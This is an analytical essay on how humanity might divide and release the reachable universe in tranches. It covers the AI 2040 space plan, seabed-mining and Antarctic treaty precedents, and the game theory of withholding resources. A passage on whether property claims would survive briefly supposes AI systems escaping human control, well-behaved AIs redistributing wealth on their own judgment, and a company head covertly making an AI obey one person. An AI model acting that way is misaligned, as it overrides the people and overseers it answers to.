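Dividing nearby stars on paper is much less risky than letting people travel to them. While every claimant is still in the solar system, a court can correct a mistaken award. The dangerous step is launching the first probe that could found a settlement and send out more probes.

JordanStone thinks later missions could probably catch up with an early one. A ship travelling at 10% of the speed of light would need over 42 years to reach the nearest star, and one travelling at 99% could leave 38 years later and arrive at about the same time. Forethought would allow early probes that were very slow or could not copy themselves, but it warns that nobody yet knows which capabilities make a probe dangerous. It also warns that a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower an enforcer sent later. This concern about enforcement is the stronger argument, because a settlement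 with a few years' head start could already have built a large industry.

Before that launch, the claimants would need to agree on who owns which stars, what rights the settlers and their descendants have, and where the closed remainder begins. They would also need a code precise enough for a machine to enforce, and a way for distant settlers to recognise a genuine amendment to it. If an AI is to enforce the code, they would need strong evidence that the AI works.

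Some of this evidence could come from within the solar system. A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes increasing everyone's resources tenfold, studying what goes wrong, and repeating. They count about nine steps to an equal share of the Sun's output, though the count would be 13 if measured by today's energy use. Settlements in the outer solar system could also practise living under a fixed code by holding back messages from Earth for years at a time.

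A ban on departures would give people time for these trials, and they would lose very little by waiting, because the reachable universe shrinks very slowly and the nearby stars would all still be there. But the ban would have to bind every state and company able to launch such a probe, because a single launch could defeat it.

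## Dividing a fixed fraction of the reachable universe

The first tranche could also be a percentage of the reachable universe. A tenth would hold about 10²⁰ stars, more than ten trillion times as many as the first shell around the Sun. If eight billion people shared that tenth equally, each would get a quarter of a galaxy, and 90% of the reachable universe would be left for later.

### The space plan in *AI 2040*

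The main proposal to release space in percentages comes from *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, and they delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends these policies and predicts their effects. It covers space in an epilogue and in a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, listed under "Speculative Analysis". Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept space out of the main text because they worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

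In Alexander's scenario, people give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons in about 2040, once they are very sure the systems share human aims. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligent AIs then solve whatever philosophical problems they can and help governments plan a future in space. One reader of the scenario describes delegates negotiating a "cosmic treaty" with help from AI assistants.

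The fullest description of the shares comes from a critical post, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, which also proposed the shells. It reports that the plan hands out claims widely and then lets people sell them for assets on Earth. A commenter on *AI 2040* calls the claims tickets and values each at a ten-billionth of the lightcone (roughly the reachable universe) "in expectation". That would be about two galaxies by Ord's count. The wording suggests a lottery for particular regions, followed by auctions that would determine how many galaxies each bidder gets.

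According to the same critic, some people in the epilogue buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. The epilogue also includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, and a set of Universal Rights that apply to the settlement of space. Readers of the scenario mention rules against slavery and torture. The authors suggest releasing 10% immediately, another 10% after a hundred years, another 10% after a thousand, and so on, instead of dividing everything at once.

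The authors don't seem strongly attached to these details. When a reader asked why the delegates wouldn't have their AI assistants work out what an ideal civilisation looks like before negotiating the treaty, one author replied that using AIs to solve such problems is "basically the right move", and that the epilogue is an attempt to show concretely what the solutions might be. The percentages are therefore better read as an example of what a treaty might contain than as a finished proposal.

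### Who would sell a galaxy

The critic compares tradable claims to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The critic's proposed ban on sales would therefore also cover indirect transfers, such as using a claim as collateral or leasing it for a thousand years. Similar restrictions already exist on Earth, where many countries ban the sale of organs and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits.

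The case for such a ban depends on what galaxies are good for. People soon have enough luxury goods, but the critic argues that the number of years a person can live may rise almost in proportion to the energy they control. On that view, someone with one galaxy would live roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand galaxies. Both lives would be extremely long, so a person today might reasonably care little about the difference. But someone who sold a galaxy to pay off a mortgage could regret it for most of their life.

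A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell, because all the money on Earth might buy only a small minority of the tickets. Average wealth is around $60,000 per person, so if buyers spent 1% of the world's wealth and everyone sold, each seller would get $600. Many poor people today would accept $600 for something they could never visit, but nobody in the scenario is that poor. Alexander describes a citizens' dividend that rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Buyers would be richer too, but sellers would not be short of money for food or rent, unlike many Russians in the 1990s, which weakens the comparison with Russia.

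Staging would also limit how much space people could sell before they understood what it was worth, as long as the law stopped them from selling future tranches in advance. If today's claimants owned rights to every later release and could trade them freely, one buyer could buy up all ten tranches in the first year.

The reserve for altruists has a different weakness. The critic expects that people who face permanent inequality will try to accumulate wealth instead of being good and hoping for a prize, and that they could easily game any measure of altruism. A judge would also have to distinguish generous people from those who give only to win galaxies worth far more than their gifts. If a tenth of the reachable universe went to a million altruists, each would get 2,000 galaxies.

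The Universal Rights leave owners free to do many things that others would dislike. One reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. A second replied that "live and let live" has worked better than wars of religion, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their beliefs within a couple of thousand years. A third asked what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful forever, a practice that could spread by imitation. This is a serious problem for the second reader's reply, which relies on beliefs changing. The second reader suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who have no idea what they are giving up. Such a rule would be hard to write, but it would address the problem more directly than a ban on slavery or torture.

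### Working the schedule

Each 10% tranche could be a tenth of the original total or a tenth of whatever remains. On the first reading, ten tranches use up everything. On the second, the share left after n tranches is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten tranches and never reaches zero.

After the first tranche, tranche n comes 10ⁿ years from now, so the second comes after a hundred years and the tenth after ten billion. The last column of the table shows how much of today's reachable universe a probe launched from the Milky Way on each date could still reach, if dark energy stays constant and the probe travels at almost the speed of light.

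| Tranche | Years from now | Undivided, if each is a tenth of the original | Undivided, if each is a tenth of the remainder | Still reachable from the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 70% | 73% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 1 million | 40% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 100 million | 20% | 43% | 98% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 10% | 39% | 83% |
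| 10 | 10 billion | 0% | 35% | 17% |
| 11 | 100 billion | – | 31% | 0.000003% |

If people wait until the scheduled dates to release the last tranches, much of what they release will be out of reach for anyone who sets out from here. By the tenth release, the Sun would have been burned out for billions of years, and about five-sixths of that tranche would be too far away to reach, assuming it is a fair sample of the whole. On the second reading, people would still hold 35% of the universe in reserve after ten rounds and would lose access to almost all of it before the eleventh.

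Settlers already in other galaxies could still reach neighbouring ones, so they would have a much better chance of using the late tranches than anyone in the Milky Way, whatever their legal share. A government could reduce this problem by releasing the most distant galaxies first, but they would be a poor first allocation. The farthest tenth lies more than 15.9 billion light-years away, so an owner would have to leave soon and travel at very nearly the speed of light, and could never send word back.

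The schedule also gives people less time to learn than it seems. A trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take at least 2.5 million years, and by then people would have completed six rounds and divided 60% of the universe (47% on the second reading). They could learn from the early rounds how claims are traded, how disputes arise and how settlement of the Milky Way is going, but they would have no experience of how an owner governs a distant galaxy.

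Even the second round requires an agreement to last a century. Alexander argues that the United States and China should not draw out their AI agreement for too long, because arms control treaties have been short-lived. The main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The supplement to *AI 2040* would address this by putting enforcing AIs on every probe, but the schedule would then depend on those AIs working for ten billion years, or on someone being able to repair them.

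Shorter intervals would avoid most of these problems. Releasing a tenth every century would complete the division in 900 years, during which the reachable universe would shrink by less than one part in five million. The tenfold gaps make sense only if people expect to keep getting wiser for a very long time, or if they want to reserve something for people who live much later.

### Which tenth?

Claimants who agree to divide ten percent of the reachable universe still have to decide which galaxies to include. They could draw galaxies at random, take every tenth galaxy on a list, or take everything in one part of the sky.

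A random draw is the easiest method to defend as fair. Galaxies vary greatly in size, but in a sample of two billion the differences almost cancel out. Even if the standard deviation of their masses were three times the average, the sample's total mass would typically be within a hundredth of a percent of one tenth of the mass of all the galaxies. One person's galaxy could still be much smaller than another's, so the owners might prefer to pool their holdings and divide the income.

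When gravity holds a group of galaxies together, the draw should award the whole group, because its members can collide and merge. It would be awkward if an owned galaxy merged with one that nobody was allowed to touch.

Taking every tenth galaxy would give a more even spread. If officials listed galaxies by distance and chose a random starting point among the first ten, every tranche would have nearly the same mix of near and far. Listing them by mass would even out sizes instead. But whoever chose the order and the starting point could favour particular galaxies. And if astronomers found a missing galaxy near the top of the list, every galaxy below it would move down one place, and nearly all the titles would change. The claimants would have to freeze the list before the draw and deal with new discoveries separately.

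Both methods scatter the owned galaxies among unowned ones. If galaxies were spread evenly, a typical one would have four or five others within ten million light-years, and about nine in ten of those would be unowned. Almost every settlement would therefore have a tempting unowned galaxy nearby that it was supposed to leave alone. The empty space between galaxies does make the boundaries clear, because nobody can enter another galaxy by mistake.

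A cone of sky would have far fewer of these borders. A cone with its point at Earth and an angle θ between its axis and its edge covers a fraction

(1 − cos θ)/2

of the sky. For one tenth, cos θ is 0.8 and θ is about 37 degrees. Only around 0.3% of the galaxies in such a cone would be within ten million light-years of its edge. Circular cones can't fill the sky without gaps or overlaps, so ten equal tranches would have to be wedges, like the segments of an orange, each 36 degrees wide. The borders of each wedge would be about two-thirds larger than a cone's.

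Inspectors in the solar system would also find wedges easier to police, because a probe's heading would show whether it was going into an open or a closed wedge. Under a random draw, there would be owned and unowned galaxies in every direction. The advantage of wedges would fade once settlers could launch sideways from a wedge they already owned.

However, wedges would divide the Milky Way very unevenly, because most of its stars lie in one direction from Earth, towards its centre. Those stars are the only large resource that anyone could reach in the next hundred thousand years, so the claimants would have to divide the Milky Way separately. Wedges also concentrate risk, because if another civilisation already occupied much of one wedge, the claimants who owned that wedge would bear the entire loss. A random draw would spread the loss among all the claimants.

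The method also affects who can use the remainder. Random selection puts early settlers next to almost every reserved galaxy, so they could reach the late tranches long after people in the Milky Way had lost the chance. Under a wedge system, most reserved galaxies would have no settled neighbours, which would make them safer from trespassers but leave more of them out of everyone's reach. A random draw seems better for a schedule that lasts billions of years, provided somebody can stop nearby settlers from moving in early. Wedges might be worth the trouble if the schedule lasts a few centuries, because inspectors could check launches.

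### A galaxy for each person who wants a world without AI

The size of the first tranche could also depend on how many people want something from it. Suppose everyone who wanted to live in a world without AI could have their own galaxy. If a tenth of the world's eight billion people accepted, they would use 4% of the reachable galaxies, by Ord's count. If a quarter accepted, they would use 10%, as much as the whole first tranche in *AI 2040*. If everyone accepted, they would use 40%.

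These figures double if there are only 10 billion galaxies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, so a promise of one galaxy each could take up a much larger share of the reachable universe than the people who made it expected.

Giving a whole galaxy to anyone who says they want a world without AI would also reward people for lying. An equal share of the first tenth is a quarter of a galaxy, so making the claim would get them four times as much. A ban on using or selling the galaxy with AI's help would discourage some false claims, but the obvious way to enforce it at that distance is with an AI.

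A galaxy is in any case an odd thing to offer these people, because few of them would want to travel for millions of years to live alone, and the ship would almost certainly need AI to get there. Most would presumably prefer to stay on Earth with others who feel the same way. Earth, or even the whole solar system, would be a tiny amount of space to reserve compared with a galaxy. The difficulty is that people who want AI would have to be persuaded to leave.

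### Dividing what nobody has mapped

In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly found lands outside Europe along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Neither country knew what lay on each side. Portugal's side turned out to include the eastern part of what is now Brazil. Sailors had no reliable way to measure longitude, and the treaty did not specify which of the islands to measure from. It also drew no line on the far side of the world, so the two countries quarrelled over the Moluccas, islands rich in spices, until 1529, when Portugal bought Spain's claim for 350,000 ducats.

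A treaty on galaxies could repeat this mistake. Astronomers have catalogued only a fraction of the galaxies within reach, and nobody knows which features will matter to a civilisation with much better technology. Large black holes may be the most valuable sources of energy, or some regions may be dangerous for reasons no one has thought of.

Random selection answers part of this objection well. Spain and Portugal each received one block, so a single unexpected coastline could make a large difference. Two billion galaxies drawn from all over the reachable universe would contain nearly the same share of whatever turned out to be valuable, including things nobody knew about at the time. A wedge would be more like the line of 1494, although matter is spread much more evenly across the sky than land is across the Earth.

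The treaty had other faults that better sampling would not have fixed. Spain and Portugal didn't consult the people who already lived in the lands they divided. A modern treaty could exclude inhabited galaxies, but owners might not discover that a galaxy was inhabited until they arrived. France and England, which had no part in the agreement between Spain and Portugal, ignored it and sent their own expeditions.

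*AI 2040* may be vulnerable on this last point. Alexander calls the countries that join its AI agreement after the United States and China "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". If the same two powers dominated a treaty on space, the others would have a reason to reject it as soon as they could launch their own probes. Giving every person an equal ticket would make the treaty more attractive to these countries, and giving their governments a real say in the rules would make it more attractive still.

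### Whether anyone would still respect the claims

*On Owning Galaxies*, which Simon Lermen posted in January 2026, rejects any planning for galactic property. It criticises the view that property rights will survive superintelligence, so that people could exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Lermen thinks this view shows "a huge lack of imagination", and finds human extinction a much less strange outcome than private ownership of galaxies.

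A reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, apparently by Alexander, concludes that the head of an AI company would find it very hard to overturn the existing order. The head and a few colleagues would have to make the company's AI obey one person's wishes instead of its published rules, without anyone else at the company finding out. The reply also concludes that few people would risk prison for this when they could become trillionaires instead. Another commenter objected that Stalin took power largely by appointing loyal people to important posts. The head of a company can do the same, and so might not need to keep the plan secret from the staff.

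That objection seems right about the secrecy, but the reply has a larger gap. It covers only a human who seizes power. Property could also lose its meaning because AI systems escape human control or because well-behaved ones decide to share things out differently. Alexander accepts both possibilities elsewhere, so he and Lermen disagree less than it seems. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that AI might kill everyone, or that benevolent superintelligences might level out inequality at once or let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* calls the futures in which oligarchs take everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for everyone.

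In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect governments to respect property on the scale of galaxies when they don't always respect it on Earth. He adds that if AIs can own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. This is a direct problem for tradable tickets, because AIs that were better investors than people could buy most of the claims without breaking any rules.

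*AI 2040* rules out the worst of these outcomes by assuming that superintelligences are aligned before anyone divides the galaxies. In that scenario, the more practical danger is that later generations refuse to honour early sales. If a few people bought most of the first tranche for $600 a ticket, a government a thousand years later could call the sales unfair and cancel them. An AI that enforced the sales could prevent this, but only by upholding a bargain that almost everyone alive by then might consider a swindle.

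## Dates, triggers and votes for releasing the rest

Release rules in real agreements usually combine dates, triggers and votes. Each method relies on different information, so different people can manipulate it.

### Fixed dates

A fixed date needs no information except the calendar. Nobody can bring it closer by cheating, and the parties will rarely disagree about whether it has arrived. They could disagree if some of them travel on fast ships, where time passes more slowly. At 99% of the speed of light, a crew would age about 14 years while a century passed on Earth, so the agreement would have to specify whose clock counts.

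The drawback of a fixed date is that people must choose it before they know what the world will be like when it comes. *AI 2040* suggests a schedule with a hundred years between the first two releases. The economy would double five times in that period if it grew at the historical rate of iron production, but if it doubled every year, people would need the Sun's entire output in less than fifty years.

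A date's firmness also depends on the procedure for changing it. Some American laws fix the dates of offshore oil lease sales, but a later Congress can change those dates. A party that expects to be weak when the date arrives has years to press for a new one.

### Measurable triggers

A trigger can depend on events after people sign the agreement. Elvis and Milligan's one-eighth limit is an example. A release could also wait until claimants were using 90% of the first tranche, or until enforcing AIs had run for fifty years without a failure. These conditions match people's reasons for waiting more closely than any date does.

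But someone has to measure use, and the companies mining the asteroids would know best how much they had taken. They could exaggerate to open the next tranche early, or waste energy until use actually reached 90%. A safety condition has the opposite weakness, because anyone who wanted the remainder to stay closed could deliberately cause a failure.

Even honest parties could disagree about how to define the space economy. Common estimates put it at around $600 billion a year, or about half a percent of world output, but they include satellite television and navigation devices. Counting only goods made from materials found in space would make the figure close to zero. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a government that disliked it could argue for the narrow definition, while a rival could use the broad one and argue that the space economy only had to double.

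Some triggers require no measurement because they are requests by one state. It is easy to check whether the state has made a request, but that state controls the timing completely.

### Votes, findings and compulsory reviews

A vote can draw on everything the voters know at the time, including things nobody thought to write into a trigger. People can manipulate a vote through who gets to vote, how much each vote counts, and bargains over unrelated matters. If the parties disagree, they may not reach a decision.

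Governments could instead ask a panel of experts to decide whether a condition has been met. This leaves less to argue about, but it makes the choice of experts more important. At the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, the governments on the Authority's Council elect all 41 members of the specialist commission that assesses applications.

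Another option is to set a date by which a review must take place. The Law of the Sea Convention, the treaty that created the Authority, requires a review of the seabed system every five years. The treaty took effect in 1994, so six reviews should have started by 2024. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025) notes that members have completed only one, in 2017.

They put off the next review again in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Twenty countries and the African Group wanted to begin it and stressed that the treaty requires it. China, Japan, India and Russia replied that a review would take time and money away from writing the mining rules. The treaty sets no consequence for a late review, so a minority that prefers the present arrangements can keep postponing it.

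A trigger can also start a waiting period. The convention originally called for a conference to reconsider the whole system 15 years after commercial mining began. Governments dropped this requirement in 1994, but the 15 years would not have started yet anyway, because commercial mining still hasn't begun.

### MacAskill's case for temporary rules

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought), MacAskill argues for delaying large-scale extraction and settlement because people don't yet know how space resources should be used. Governments could ban certain uses, require multilateral approval, sign non-binding agreements or promote norms. He warns that many of the essay's ideas may be misguided.

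MacAskill thinks governments don't take the subject seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. This may be the best argument for his "if... then" norms, such as restrictions that start when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. A government that expects no such boom would expect to give up almost nothing by agreeing. But it might back out as the threshold approached and it had more to give up.

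He also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements opened after five years, and the resulting agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat is only one case, though, and its members could renegotiate their shares of a satellite network much more easily than anyone could take back a settled star system.

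The period could also be measured in computation instead of years. This makes some sense if AI systems do most of the thinking, because the law would last for a certain amount of thought. But the owners of data centres could end the period sooner by running more calculations, even useless ones. If the world's computing doubled every year, a period set at 20 years of computing at today's rate would end in less than four years.

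When a permit to mine an asteroid expires, the asteroid returns to the reserve, but when a ban on mining expires, anyone may start. If governments applied Jefferson's rule to a ban on settling the remainder, the whole remainder would open after 19 years unless they agreed to renew the ban. MacAskill's wishes for delay and for temporary laws are therefore most compatible when the laws that expire are the ones that grant access.

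### How much warning a 1% threshold gives

If the space economy doubles every d years and Earth's every D years, the time the space economy takes to grow r-fold relative to Earth's is

t = log₂(r) / (1/d − 1/D).

The table assumes that Earth's economy grows by 3% a year, so D is about 23 years. The last column allows governments three years to act after the space economy reaches 1%, with one year for collecting statistics and two for debating them. The six-month row uses MacAskill's example of growth that would be highly destabilising.

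| Doubling time of the space economy | From 0.1% to 1% of Earth's | From 1% to equal size | Size three years after reaching 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 58 years | 116 years | 1.1% |
| 3 years (robot production today) | 11 years | 23 years | 1.8% |
| 20 months (automated industry, half of output reinvested) | 6 years | 12 years | 3.2% |
| 1 year (automated industry, maximum growth) | 3.5 years | 7 years | 7.3% |
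| 6 months (MacAskill's example) | 20 months | 3.4 years | 59% |

The threshold works well in the top two rows. In the bottom row, the space economy would be more than half the size of Earth's before anyone applied the rule, and the companies subject to it might be more powerful than the governments enforcing it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would gain only another 20 months.

A boom on Earth could also make the threshold misleading. If both economies doubled every six months, the space economy could grow a thousandfold in five years without getting any closer to 1% of Earth's. A trigger based on the growth rate of the space economy, or on the share of the Sun's light that people collect, would avoid this. But growth rates are erratic when an industry is small, so one large project could set off a growth-rate trigger by accident.

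### The two-year rule for the seabed

In the seabed system, a single state can trigger a release rule. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), a state whose company intends to apply for a mining licence can ask the Authority to finish its rules on commercial mining. The Council then has two years to adopt them. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan.

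Nauru, one of the world's smallest countries, made the request in June 2021. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had told investors it expected to start mining in 2024, according to Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations*.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with the rules unfinished. Twelve days later, the Authority's Council repeated that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules (International Seabed Authority, 2023). It did not settle what the clause required, but agreed to return to the question if somebody applied. TerraDaily reported at the time that the Authority now had to consider applications but did not necessarily have to grant them. The words "provisionally approve" seem to require more than consideration. However, a plan has to satisfy the convention's general principles, so the Council might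 have found grounds to refuse.

The Council also set a new target of 2025, which its chairman described as indicative. Nauru's delegate complained that the wording was vague and contained no firm deadline. The Council missed the target. By July 2026 it had gone through the full draft twice, but its members still disagreed about environmental costs, monopolies and the rights of coastal states, among other things. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46 countries in favour of a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The Council will next meet in March and July 2027, according to a separate Earth Negotiations Bulletin report (2026).

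Nobody has tested the default, because it applies only when an application is pending. The Metals Company had hoped for the Authority's first commercial licence, but SpaceDaily reported in July 2025 that the company had turned to the US government instead. The United States is not a party to the convention and has its own law for licensing seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such licences, including those for international waters.

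The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has since certified the company's application to explore. Conservation groups sued over this on 30 September 2026, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected decisions on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

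The company has also kept its place in the international system. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the Council extended the exploration contract of the company's Nauru subsidiary in July 2026. The Council had also asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. Two of the company's subsidiaries challenged this inquiry before an international tribunal. These are the first cases of their kind, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that the tribunal's orders of 18 July do not settle them. However, the judges told the Authority to give the subsidiaries information about how the inquiry came about.

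The deadline probably made governments work faster, but it did not get them to agree. The vague default also gave the company little reason to wait for them, although a friendlier government in Washington may explain the company's change of course just as well. Delay also hurt other companies. The chair of the Authority's commission reported in 2026 that many contractors had spent far less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the lack of mining rules.

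A company that wants to explore the seabed usually has to propose enough area for two mines, and the Authority reserves half for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is supposed to run. If the Enterprise doesn't apply to use a reserved area within 15 years, the company that gave it up may apply, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years start when the area is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. The Enterprise is still not independent, so no company can apply this way yet. In July 2026, members of the Authority complained that some applications to the United States already overlapped with the reserved areas.

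### Antarctica after 2048

The ban on mining in Antarctica, part of a protocol that governments adopted in 1991, has no end date. Many people believe it expires in 2048, which *The Madrid Protocol*, a page by the Australian Antarctic Program, calls a common misconception. The rules for reconsidering the ban do become easier in 2048, 50 years after the protocol came into force on 14 January 1998.

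Until then, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every Consultative Party, meaning every country with a vote on how Antarctica is run. After that, any one of them can call a review conference. *The Antarctic Treaty*, by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, reproduces the article that sets the conditions for changing the ban after such a conference. A majority of all parties would have to adopt the change, including three quarters of the countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties would then have to ratify it, including all of the 1991 group. The proposal must also include a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms, and the ban continues until that system is in force.

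Each of the 26 countries in the 1991 group therefore keeps a veto over ending the ban, even after 2048. But the United States insisted on a limit to that veto during the negotiations. If a conference adopts a change and it is not in force three years later, any party can leave the protocol by giving two years' notice. A single country could still block the change, but the others could free themselves from the ban by leaving. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, the first departures could take effect in 2053.

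A country that wants to use this exit must first persuade most of the other parties; the failure of its own proposal is not enough. The reserve is therefore a strong default, but a frustrated majority can leave.

The ban also shows how much the default can matter before a system starts. In 1988 the same governments adopted a convention that could have allowed some mining. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in seeking a ban. The others could not proceed without them, so Antarctica stayed closed to mining while the governments negotiated the protocol.

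However, the protocol has faced less pressure than the seabed rules. Ice covers nearly all of Antarctica, and no company has been close to mining there. The protocol's record is therefore weak evidence about whether a reserve would survive once somebody had a profitable project and a government willing to license it.

### When nobody agrees

Every release rule needs a default for when the parties reach no decision. Keeping the remainder closed favours people who are content with what they already have. The largest owners of the first tranche may not want anyone else to catch up, and they can prevent it just by blocking agreement. Opening the remainder to all favours whoever has probes ready, because they can stall the talks until the deadline and then launch them.

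The seabed agreement shows how strongly voting rules can favour one outcome. When the Authority's commission recommends a mining plan, the Council approves it automatically after 60 days unless it votes to refuse or extends the deadline. A refusal needs two thirds of the members voting and a majority in each of several groups of states, three of which have only four members. Two countries in one of those groups could therefore secure approval even if the other 34 Council members opposed it. If the commission makes no recommendation, the rules favour the plan's opponents, because approval then needs two thirds.

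Requiring unanimity makes the default even more powerful, because the default can then prevail even when almost every party wants the opposite. Suppose a decision needs the consent of 26 parties and each is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all agree is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. If they need unanimity to release a tranche, it will probably stay closed, and if they need unanimity to extend a ban, the ban will probably lapse. With a three-quarters majority, either decision would pass more than 99.9% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative.

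There is a good reason to keep most of the cosmic endowment in reserve by default. Settlers would be very hard to remove, so governments may never be able to correct a mistaken release, whereas they can correct a mistaken delay at the next meeting. Even a century of deadlock would put almost nothing out of reach. The case for waiting is weaker inside the solar system, where people might urgently need resources.

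If the reserve can never open, governments that see no lawful way to get a share have more reason to leave the agreement or never join it. To reduce this risk, a release could require unanimity for the first fifty years and a three-quarters majority afterwards. Unlike the Antarctic protocol, the agreement would have to apply the lower threshold to the final approval as well as the conference vote.

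The default could specify who receives a tranche as well as when it opens. If talks failed and the next tranche was split equally among all claimants, nobody could gain by stalling and then launching first. Claimants who expected less than an equal share from a negotiated deal would still have a reason to let the talks fail, whether or not they had the fastest ships.

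## Withheld resources as a reason to keep cooperating

A default settles what should happen when talks fail, but it only works if the parties obey it. No court or police force has authority over the states that could launch probes, so those states would have to prefer keeping their agreement to breaking it. Holding back some of the resources can help, because a party that breaks the rules can lose its share of every later tranche.

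Economists call an arrangement like this a self-enforcing agreement. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the basic rule that a party stops cooperating if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. If people divided all of space at once, nobody would get more of it by continuing to cooperate, and only trade, reputation or force would hold the parties to their promises.

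### How much a cheat would lose

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the size of each tranche affects this incentive. Each round releases a fraction f of what is left. The parties discount each round by d, so a galaxy one round away is worth d times as much to them as a galaxy now. Just after the first division, the value of all future rounds, as a share of the whole, is

f·d·(1 − f) / (1 − d·(1 − f)).

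The formula sums an infinite series. The second tranche is f(1 − f) of the whole and is weighted by d, the third is f(1 − f)² and is weighted by d², and so on.

| Fraction released each round (f) | Impatient parties (d = 0.5) | d = 0.9 | Patient parties (d = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 24% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
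| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With d = 0.9, the value peaks near 0.52 when each round releases 24% of what is left. Releasing 90% at once leaves the parties little to lose. Releasing 1% at a time gives even less leverage, although 99% of space is still in reserve, because most of it will arrive too late for the parties to care. In general, the value peaks at f = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − d, and the peak value is (1 − s)/(1 + s). The more patient the parties are, the more slowly a scheme can release space and still give them a strong reason to cooperate.

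They are less patient from one round to the next when the rounds are further apart. If people discount the future by 3% a year, d is 0.9 when rounds are about three and a half years apart. When rounds are a century apart, d falls to 0.05, and the future is worth at most 1.3% of the whole, whatever the value of f. For d to be 0.9 with rounds a century apart, people would have to discount by only about 0.1% a year.

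Even people that patient would get little from the schedule in *AI 2040*, in which the gaps between releases grow tenfold. If each tranche is a tenth of the original total, all the tranches after the first are together worth 0.13 of the whole to them, nearly all of it from the second and third. Releasing a tenth every century would raise the figure to 0.56.

These values are for all the parties together, and a cheat loses only its own part. Suppose n equal parties share each tranche, and one of them could seize the others' shares of the current tranche. It would gain n − 1 shares now and lose one share of every later tranche. With d = 0.9, forfeiture would deter this among up to three parties when f is 24%, five when f is 10%, and nine when f is 1%. Small tranches are therefore better at deterring seizure of the current tranche, while medium-sized ones are better at deterring a breach whose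 profit doesn't depend on the size of the tranche. A party that could seize the entire remainder at once would always gain by doing so, since it would get everyone's future shares, and sooner.

The formula also assumes that a second galaxy is worth as much as the first. If one galaxy already gives people nearly everything they want, they would not give up much to secure another. This favors a small first tranche, because people who are not yet satisfied have more to lose. The argument is weaker for people who want to live as long as possible, if lifespan rises with the energy they control.

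### Why irreversible steps have to be gradual

The idea of dividing a bargain to make it safer goes back at least to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to keep its money once the other has paid, so neither wants to go first. If they split the gifts into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith and stop at the first missed payment, so neither ever risks more than one instalment.

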